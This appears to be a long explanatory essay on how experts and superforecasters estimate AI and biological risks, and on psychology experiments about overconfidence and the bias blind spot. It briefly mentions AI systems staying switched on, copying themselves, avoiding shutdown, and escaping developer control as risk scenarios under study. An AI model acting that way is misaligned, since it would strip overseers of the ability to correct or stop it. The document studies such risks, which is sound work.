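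The experts who worried least also knew least about AI safety concepts. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that others overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But that correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

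Field's survey also included a small experiment on this point. Each participant read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that avoided the subject of catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people reached this stage, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

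*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a study with far more argument, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to attend to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

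Their main task, which resembled an assumption check, was to find "cruxes", near-term events that would change their minds about the long-term risk. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, this person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the original 25%, as they should (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

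One of the best cruxes the groups shared was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5. So even after weeks of working out what would change their minds, participants did not expect this answer to change them much by 2030.

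Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement. Their long-run forecasts were similar. Both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, and the sceptics put the risk of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group. They disagreed more about timing and started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in arguments with many steps. The exercise identified where the groups disagreed but did not settle the disagreement. It had no comparison group, and most of the shorter-run questions will not resolve until 2030.

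### Accuracy on resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

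Both groups expected too little of AI. The institute compared what had happened with the probabilities that participants had given in 2022:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
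| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but the climate technology results make it doubtful that this was because they understood AI. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. They may simply have been more optimistic about technology, although the AI and climate experts were probably mostly different people.

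Individual participants did not beat simple algorithms that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the difference in accuracy between the groups, but the medians still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

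Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A correlation in either direction would have been a reason to trust the more accurate participants' long-term estimates. But the lack of correlation is weak evidence, because the AI questions may all have depended on one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, and participants differed so little in accuracy that a real link would be difficult to detect.

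In an earlier forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt also found that both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters predicted AI scores that were too low on tests such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' were still too low. Seeing results may help most when people know the field well enough to learn from them, but two years of data cannot establish that.

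More recent forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP members forecast the best score that any AI model would reach on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that the four best earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but the error was a few problems rather than five years of progress.

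LEAP members also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, which already exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two.

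Forecasters' backgrounds made less difference in LEAP than in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and that where they don't, the experts tend to expect more progress. It also reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. People with different training may therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

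Even a careful survey can fail to measure what people believe. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report because of an error involving the framing of one question, which the commentator titotal later explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The question asked members to predict what others would conclude, rather than to give their own probability.

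### Biological risk and a laboratory trial

Estimates of biological risk depend partly on what people think AI models can do, so misjudging those abilities can distort the estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

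Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

Someone who held both median views could not have given AI more than a 20% chance of passing the test in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% already makes up the whole 0.3%. Once the model had passed, that person would have had to raise the estimate fivefold to be consistent. This is only an illustration, since medians do not describe any real individual, but it shows how an outdated belief about AI can distort a risk estimate even if the reasoning about epidemics is sound.

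A later panel did not raise its estimate in this way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the threshold. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and the later one used a slightly wider definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Some of its members may not have known about o3. People may also be poor at predicting how much a piece of news would change their estimates, which matters for any form that asks evaluators what would change their minds.

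This second survey was mainly meant to predict the results of a randomised trial. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the group without language models, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

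| Group | Forecast without language models | Error | Forecast with language models | Error | Difference between the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | +1.4 | 16% | +10.8 | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | +23.4 | 40% | +34.8 | +10 |
| All 77 people | 12% | +5.4 | 27% | +21.8 | +15 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | | 5.2% | | −1.4 |

The forecasts are medians, and the errors and differences are in percentage points. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, the opposite of what one would expect from the virologists' laboratory knowledge. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. With such small samples, however, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the usual level. When Parry and colleagues resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

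The virologists expected language models to add about 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8 (last column). Their larger error was to think that nearly a third of novices would succeed without one. People who do laboratory work every day may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners.

The trial result is imprecise. The percentages represent about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the true success rate with language models could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' forecast of 16% is just outside that range, and the overall median of 27% is far outside it. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. Forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated the trial, the success rate with language models would rise slowly, to 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

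Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having learned the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the answers originally ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and this range narrowed considerably. But participants had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the narrowing.

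Forecasters' accuracy again made little difference to their estimates of the larger risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. Both figures are well within the spread of individual estimates.

### Errors that everyone shares

People are not randomly assigned to be virologists, superforecasters or AI safety researchers. Worry about AI may lead someone into safety research, and working there may then increase the worry, so we cannot tell from a survey how much of it comes from the job. When one group estimates 20% and another 0.12%, the difference shows only that at least one estimate is far from the truth.

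Where outcomes are known, the groups mostly erred in the same direction as each other. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all overestimated how much language models would help novices in the laboratory trial. Because the errors in these two cases were in opposite directions, an evaluator cannot correct for them by always assuming that AI is stronger, or weaker, than it seems.

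Shared errors limit how much a background statement can correct. A virologist who forecast 40% for the novices with language models was 35 points too high. If the virologist suspected a professional bias and moved all the way to the whole panel's median of 27%, the forecast would still be 22 points too high, because the whole panel made the same mistake and nothing in the virologist's own history stands out as its cause. Likewise, a superforecaster who adopted the experts' view of the Mathematical Olympiad would have moved only from 2.3% to 8.6% for something that happened.

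An assumption check could in principle go further, since it applies to a belief whether or not colleagues share it. Active Site's trial was the kind of test the security engineer in the earlier example named on the form. But people can only list assumptions they notice, and they may be least likely to notice one that everyone around them shares.

An evaluator could avoid that difficulty by comparing an estimate with something from outside the group, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend. Individual participants in the tournament were no more accurate than such extrapolations over the 38 questions as a whole. This comparison would not have helped with the laboratory trial, which had no earlier results to extrapolate from.

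## Experiments on questioning one's own reasons

An assumption check helps only if it brings overlooked evidence to mind. Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking people why their answers might be wrong. They usually test students on general-knowledge questions, which can be scored immediately.

### Reasons for and against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran the classic experiment, reported in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). They recruited 73 paid volunteers through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and analysed the answers of 68. Each question had two possible answers, for example whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants first answered ten questions and gave a probability from 50 to 100% that each answer was right. For another ten questions of similar difficulty, they began by writing down every reason they could think of for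 and against both answers, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 7. They spent about three minutes on each question.

With the reasons, overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, and the Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. The reliability term fell from 0.022 to 0.005. Resolution rose from 0.009 to 0.018. The rise may have been chance, but resolution did not fall, so participants had not become better calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence, as happens in version (c) of the 100 calls.

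Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so practice or extra effort might explain the improvement. To check, Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment with 200 volunteers, who answered 30 ordinary questions and then 30 more on which they chose an answer, wrote down a reason and only then stated their confidence. One group wrote a reason that supported the answer. Its overconfidence fell only from 9.8 points to 9.4, which is evidence against both explanations. Another group wrote a reason against the answer. The fall in its reliability term from 0.015 to 0.009 was statistically significant, but the fall in its overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2 was not.

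A third group wrote one supporting reason and one contrary reason. Koriat and colleagues counted this version as a failure because the improvement was not significant. But the reliability term fell from 0.012 to 0.006, the same drop as in the group that wrote only a contrary reason, so the experiment does not establish that a supporting reason cancels the benefit of a contrary one. There is still reason to suspect that it does. People who wrote both often used the contrary reason only to qualify the supporting one, and another 44 participants who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing did not improve.

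Many participants found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people asked for contrary reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers left these 11 people out of the main analysis, though the improvement was still significant with them included. An organisation that uses such a form would need someone to read what evaluators write.

### How a contrary reason changes a judgement

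According to Koriat and colleagues, people answering a question first search their memory until they settle on an answer, then review the evidence and decide how confident to be. They favour supporting evidence at both stages. Over ten questions, the average participant wrote 18.3 reasons for the possible answers and 13.4 against them. Asking for contrary reasons makes people search for evidence they would otherwise miss or ignore.

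Thinking of a reason against an answer can change either the answer or the confidence in it. Someone inclined to say that the Sabines lived in India might, when asked for a reason against, remember a painting of Roman soldiers carrying off Sabine women. They would then probably switch to the right answer, Rome. Someone who had already chosen Rome might think of a weak objection, keep the answer and lower their confidence from 90% to 75%. This worsens the Brier score for this question because the answer was right, but similar reductions across many questions improve the average score if the person is usually too confident.

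In the first experiment, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points. Lower confidence accounted for 2.3 points of the fall and more right answers for the other 4.0, though the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant by itself.

Participants' confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with how strong they rated their first reason for it, but hardly at all with how strong they rated the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for objections lowers people's confidence in general, but that they still use supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence. If evaluators do the same, a serious objection may change their estimate no more than a trivial one.

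Giving people a specific task seems to reduce bias more than asking them to be fair. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied how people assess new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Across two experiments with 150 participants, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. This is plausible because people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, and someone who already feels fair has no reason to change their approach. Koriat and colleagues describe a similar result for hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it had been predictable. Warning people about the bias did not reduce it, but asking them to explain how an event that had not happened might have come about reduced it greatly.

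In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that, in a real-world setting, an anchor value influenced experts less if they were asked for arguments against it. This is one of the few experiments to use experts, and their task resembles that of an evaluator who starts from an earlier verdict of "very low". Evaluators might therefore ask why the earlier verdict could be wrong, as well as why their new estimate could be.

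### Listing what one does not know

An evaluator may have no good argument for a different answer and still lack important information. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2017) compared two prompts, one for each of these problems. In response to the first, participants gave two reasons why a rejected answer might be right, much as in the earlier experiments. In response to the second, they listed two pieces of missing information that would help to settle the question. When asked which of four cars has the largest engine, for example, a participant might write that they don't know whether one of them is a saloon or an SUV.

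The researchers first tried the prompts on 254 people from a university subject pool in Los Angeles, who answered eight questions with four options each. They randomly assigned each person to one of the prompts or to no prompt. A later experiment used 250 members of an online panel, with an average age of about 49. These participants answered ten two-option questions without a prompt and then ten with one of the two prompts, again assigned at random.

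The table shows changes in confidence and accuracy separately. Each cell gives the result without the prompt, then with it. In the Los Angeles experiment, the two results come from different people, while in the others they come from the same people answering different questions.

| Experiment and prompt | Mean confidence (%) | Right answers (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat and colleagues, all reasons for and against | 72.0 → 69.7 | 62.9 → 66.9 | 9.1 → 2.8 |
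| Koriat and colleagues, one reason against | 71.3 → 70.4 | 63.8 → 65.3 | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| Walters and colleagues, Los Angeles, reasons for another answer | 61.1 → 61.4 | 37.6 → 44.2 | 23.5 → 17.2 |
| Walters and colleagues, Los Angeles, missing information | 61.1 → 56.8 | 37.6 → 41.3 | 23.5 → 15.5 |
| Walters and colleagues, online panel, reasons for another answer | 68.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 62.6 | 4.5 → 3.4 |
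| Walters and colleagues, online panel, missing information | 67.8 → 62.8 | 62.3 → 62.0 | 5.5 → 0.8 |

Considering another answer had inconsistent effects. In the Los Angeles experiment, it raised accuracy by 6.6 points but did not change confidence. In the online panel, it lowered confidence slightly but did not improve accuracy. These two later experiments only partly support the 1980 finding, because neither found a fall in overconfidence that was significant at the usual level.

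Listing missing information lowered confidence by 4 to 5 points in both experiments and significantly reduced overconfidence. It did not reliably raise accuracy. It also did not clearly reduce overconfidence more than the other prompt did, since the difference could easily have been due to chance in either experiment.

A prompt that lowers everyone's confidence would make well-calibrated people underconfident. Walters and colleagues therefore split the panel's questions by topic. On topics where people were usually overconfident, such as the calories in food, listing missing information cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other topics, where people were already slightly underconfident, it made almost no difference (−2.6 points to −3.9). This suggests that people lower their confidence mainly when they have reason to, but the difference in effect between the two kinds of topic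 fell just short of statistical significance.

The prompt can only help people find what Walters and colleagues call retrievable unknowns, which are gaps they would recognise if they thought about them. For example, it can lead an analyst to ask whether a country has enriched uranium, but only if the analyst already knows that a nuclear weapon needs it. Similarly, the security engineer in the earlier example recognised a gap in laboratory knowledge, but might not know which steps depend on skills that no protocol describes.

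### Averaging one's own estimates

When the answer is a quantity, people can make a second estimate and average it with the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed basing the second estimate on contrary assumptions. Their instructions come close to an assumption check. Participants assume that their first estimate is wrong and think of reasons why, including which of their assumptions might be mistaken. They then decide whether these reasons imply that the estimate was too high or too low, and estimate again.

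Averaging helps most when the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose that the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, an error of 10:

| Second estimate | Average | Error of the average | Compared with the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95 | 5 | Better |
| 70 | 90 | 10 | No change |
| 60 | 85 | 15 | Worse |
| 104 | 107 | 7 | Better |
| 120 | 115 | 15 | Worse |

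More generally, if the first estimate is too high by e, the average is closer to the truth than the first estimate whenever the second lies between 3e below the truth and e above it. The second estimate can therefore be almost three times as wrong as the first and still help if it falls on the other side of the truth, but it has to be more accurate than the first if it falls on the same side.

The five-step form asks evaluators to revise their estimate, not to average the old and new ones. The security engineer moved from 40% to 16%, and the average of these is 28%. If the true figure is 30%, the average is more accurate than either estimate. If it is 1%, the average is more accurate than 40% but undoes half of a good correction.

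When probabilities are very small, averaging two estimates can increase the error by one measure and reduce it by another. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and an evaluator first says 0.1% and then, on contrary assumptions, 5%. The average, 2.55%, is further from the true risk than the first estimate in percentage points (1.55 compared with 0.9) but much closer as a ratio, since the first estimate was wrong by a factor of 10 and the average by a factor of about 2.5.

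Herzog and Hertwig tested their method on 101 students at the University of Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Fifty of them followed the instructions above for their second estimates, and the other 51 estimated again without them. Averaging each student's two estimates reduced the typical error by 4.1% in the first group and 0.3% in the second. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth 13.6% of the time with the instructions and 7.9% without them. For 12 of the 50 students given the instructions, the average was typically less accurate than the first estimate.

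Averaging with another participant's estimate reduced the error more, by 7.1%. An evaluator who can ask a colleague should probably do that first, at least if the colleague's errors are reasonably independent.

The extra benefit of the contrary assumptions depends on the measure used. Herzog and Hertwig calculated the improvement on each question and took each person's median. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, objected that people who simply estimated again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, while those following the instructions did so less than 1% of the time. Repeated answers count as zero improvement and pull the median towards zero. For example, someone who repeats three answers out of five and improves the other two by 15 years each has a median improvement of zero, although the average improvement is six years.

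White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, errors in both groups fell by 5.1 years from about 131 years, so the contrary assumptions gave no extra benefit. In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig accepted that the result depended on the measure. They argued that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact that the analysis should include.

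Their defence explains why the instructions might help, but not whether the instructions made the final estimates more accurate overall. Both sides agree that averaging two of one's own estimates helps a little. An evaluator could get at least part of this benefit by estimating again after a delay, without any special reasoning. Herzog and Hertwig cite earlier work by Vul and Pashler in which a longer gap between the two estimates increased the gain, probably because the first estimate had less influence on the second.

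### When looking for objections backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing ten objections instead of two, as a thorough evaluator might, can make people surer of what they already believed. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed ways the other side might have won.

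In an experiment with 79 students, those who did not know how a war had ended gave an average probability of 48.3% to the victory they were asked about. Students who knew the outcome were asked what probability they would have given without knowing it. They gave the actual result 58.2% on average, a hindsight bias of about 10 points. Those who knew the outcome and had also been asked for ten ways the war could have gone differently gave it 68.0%, roughly doubling the bias.

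The likely explanation is that people treat difficulty as evidence. When they struggle to think of a seventh or eighth way the other side could have won, they conclude that there are few. Participants asked for ten thoughts managed 8.8 on average, and their median rating of the task's difficulty was 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked for two. Sanna and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same effect outside hindsight. In that study, people who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six.

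Asking for fewer objections avoided the backfire but did not clearly remove the bias. Students who listed two objections gave the actual outcome a probability of 54.3%, not significantly different from the 58.2% given by those who listed none. With only about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

How people explain the difficulty matters too. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked participants for either four or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Asking for 12 increased hindsight bias, except among participants who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Experts may therefore be more at risk than novices, because they have less reason to blame ignorance when they run out of objections. A virologist who cannot think of a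 fifth way for a safeguard to fail may conclude that there isn't one. Nobody in these experiments was an expert, so this is only a prediction.

The students in Oregon had also been asked for every reason they could find, with no sign of a backfire. But they had no quota, and they stopped after about three reasons per question. A form that asks for the one or two best objections and requires no more is consistent with both results.

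Explaining why something might happen can also make it seem more likely, even when the event is hypothetical. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. An evaluator who writes a detailed account of how an AI model could escape its developer's control may then judge the escape more likely because it has become easy to imagine. An equally detailed account of how the safeguards would stop it could have the opposite effect. People who explain two possible outcomes tend to show less of this bias than people who explain only one. The second outcome need not be the opposite of the first, but it does have to seem plausible to them.

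Despite the explanation effect, writing a justification does not always raise confidence. In the second experiment by Koriat and colleagues, people who wrote a reason for the answer they had just chosen were no more confident than before (72.2% without the reason and 71.6% with it), probably because they had already thought of the reason. Explanation may be more dangerous when an evaluator had not considered a scenario until they were asked to explain it, whether on a form or by a colleague.

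### From trivia to AI risk

Professionals can benefit from considering alternatives, at least in their own field. Ness Labs quotes the psychologist Hal Arkes on an experiment in which neuropsychologists were told the correct diagnosis and asked what probability they would have given it beforehand. Those who first explained how each of the other diagnoses might have been right showed 71% less hindsight bias. However, they had a short list of familiar conditions to consider and already knew the correct diagnosis, advantages that evaluators of new AI models lack.

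The choice of questions also affects how much overconfidence there is to correct. Juslin, Winman and Olsson criticise the way researchers have inferred biased thinking from overconfidence on general-knowledge questions. For example, unusually hard or misleading questions can make people look overconfident even if they weigh the evidence without bias. Walters and colleagues therefore drew the questions for their online panel at random from a database of 778,169. Overconfidence without a prompt was about 5 points, compared with 23.5 in Los Angeles, although the change from four options to two may account for some of the difference. To find out whether evaluators of AI models are overconfident at all, researchers would have to test them on questions like the ones they face.

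Lower confidence can also sharply raise estimates of rare events. On a two-option question, people who become less sure move towards 50%. Walters and colleagues expect that awareness of missing information will generally pull estimates towards what someone with no information would say. If a prompt moved evaluators a tenth of the way to 50%, an estimate of 40% would rise only to 41%, but an estimate of 1% would rise to 5.9%, almost six times as high. That would be an improvement if evaluators generally underestimate rare harms, but otherwise it would introduce an upward bias. It may be safer to respond to missing information by widening the range and leaving the central estimate unchanged. Walters and colleagues suggest that their prompt might also help with ranges, but they did not test this.

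Most importantly, participants in these experiments often had the contrary evidence in memory. So did some of the forecasters who made errors about AI. The virologists who overestimated the novices could probably have remembered beginners who failed, if someone had asked why their forecast might be too high. But the biosecurity experts who expected AI to match a team of virologists only after 2030 could not have found the right date from memory. They might have recalled earlier surprises and allowed for faster progress, but they needed a new test to learn the actual date.

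## Experiments on examining and declaring one's own bias

In the experiments on contrary reasons, people re-examined the case they were judging. In the background statement, the first step of the five-step form, evaluators are meant to examine themselves instead. This can reduce bias only if people can find their biases when they look for them. Psychologists have tested this ability since the early 2000s, mostly on students and online volunteers, and it seems to be poor.

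### The bias blind spot

People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, first asked 24 Stanford students to read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one. They gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so 30 students in the following year's class compared themselves with their classmates. They gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap.

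The students thought themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own work will take). People find out that they have these failings, for instance when they miss a deadline. Similarly, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport thought themselves less prone than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but equally prone to biases that people do notice. However, the rarely noticed biases were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so vanity may explain part of the difference.

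Pronin and colleagues then tested whether people recognise a bias they have just shown. Of 91 students who rated their own character, 79 placed themselves above the average Stanford student. The students then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average, and said how the most objective measures available would compare with their own ratings. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) thought these measures would be less flattering, and 13% thought their own ratings had been too modest.

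Some of the 79 were presumably right about themselves. But if the sample was typical and half of the 91 really were above average, at least 33 of the 79 (42%) overrated themselves, many more than admitted it.

In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenters randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The students in these pairs believed that the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57). Nearly all the difference came from students with high scores, who thought their partners were making excuses. When the experimenters asked instead whether the opinions showed a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was not significant.

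### Why people find no bias when they look

Pronin (2009), in *The Introspection Illusion*, attributes the blind spot to how people look for bias. They check themselves for bias by searching their thoughts for an unfair motive or a feeling of partiality. Most biases leave no such trace, so people find nothing and conclude that they are objective. They cannot search other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their actions. Pronin calls this excessive trust in one's own thoughts and feelings the introspection illusion.

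Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tested the explanation with another bogus test of social intelligence. This time the experimenters told every test-taker that they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and said whether their score might have biased the rating. Observers saw the score and the rating. The more harshly a test-taker rated the test, the more bias observers saw (a correlation of 0.48). Test-takers' own views of their bias did not correlate significantly with their harshness (0.17). While thinking aloud, only three of the 27 said anything that suggested they might be biased. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, in which people rated their own character.

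The observers were not necessarily better judges of the test than the test-takers. The test was bogus, so a test-taker who dismissed it after a low score was right to, though perhaps for a bad reason. Likewise, an evaluator's commercial interest may explain a risk rating of "low" without making it wrong.

People do notice their own bias when it comes with a feeling, but the feeling can mislead them. Pronin describes an experiment in which students at a selective American university read about a plan to mark down applicants from the north-eastern states. Most students opposed the plan, and those from the north-east opposed it no more than the others. The materials were on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the colour had been irritating people. North-eastern students who were told this considered themselves less biased than those who weren't, presumably because they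 blamed their annoyance on the paper. The effect was barely statistically significant. If evaluators behave in the same way, they may declare a bias when they are annoyed with a developer but not when they have calmly anchored on last year's verdict.

People more easily report influences they have consciously considered. In another experiment Pronin describes, researchers randomly attached Democratic or Republican backing to ballot proposals with no obvious party slant. The label strongly affected how people said they would vote, although they saw less of this influence than observers did. Those who had mentioned their party's position when listing their thoughts were more likely to admit that it had swayed them. A background statement may therefore capture a loyalty the evaluator had in mind while judging, but miss one that affected the judgement without the evaluator noticing.

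Pronin and Kugler also tried teaching people about the limits of introspection. One group of students read an article on how unconscious cues affect behaviour and how little introspection reveals about them. A comparison group read an unrelated scientific article. Both groups then took part in what they believed was a separate study, where they rated how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates. The comparison group showed the usual blind spot, rating themselves as less biased than their classmates, but the group that had read about introspection did not.

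This is the most encouraging result for self-examination, but Pronin and Kugler measured what people said about themselves, not whether the lesson made their later judgements less biased. An evaluator could learn to write "I am probably as biased as anyone else" and still give the same risk estimate as before.

### Replications and intelligence

The blind spot has replicated well. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, found it again when they repeated two of the 2002 studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 participants. As in the original, it was stronger for biases than for ordinary shortcomings, with a difference of 0.43 standard deviations in the replication. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it in two experiments with 1,057 Canadian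 and American adults, who rated the average participant about half a point more biased than themselves on a seven-point scale. Mandel and colleagues also cite studies in which forensic experts saw much less bias in their own work than in that of other forensic experts.

The evidence that introspection explains the blind spot is weaker. Pronin and Kugler found that people relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel and colleagues' participants reported relying more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, though this preference was weaker when they judged themselves. Differences in reliance on introspection accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. Both studies also depend on people's reports of their own thinking, which are unreliable according to the theory itself.

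Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot comes partly from the wording of the task. Participants first read that people in general show a certain bias. They may repeat this when rating the average person but see no reason to apply it to themselves. In support, Mandel and colleagues found that ratings of others varied less than self-ratings and more often lay above the middle of the scale. The second finding adds little, since it follows almost automatically from higher average ratings for others. The first 2002 survey provides better evidence, because students also rated one of their parents. They thought the parent less biased than the average American and generally no more biased than themselves. But the students in the bogus-test pairs judged a particular person whose score and opinion they had seen, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole blind spot.

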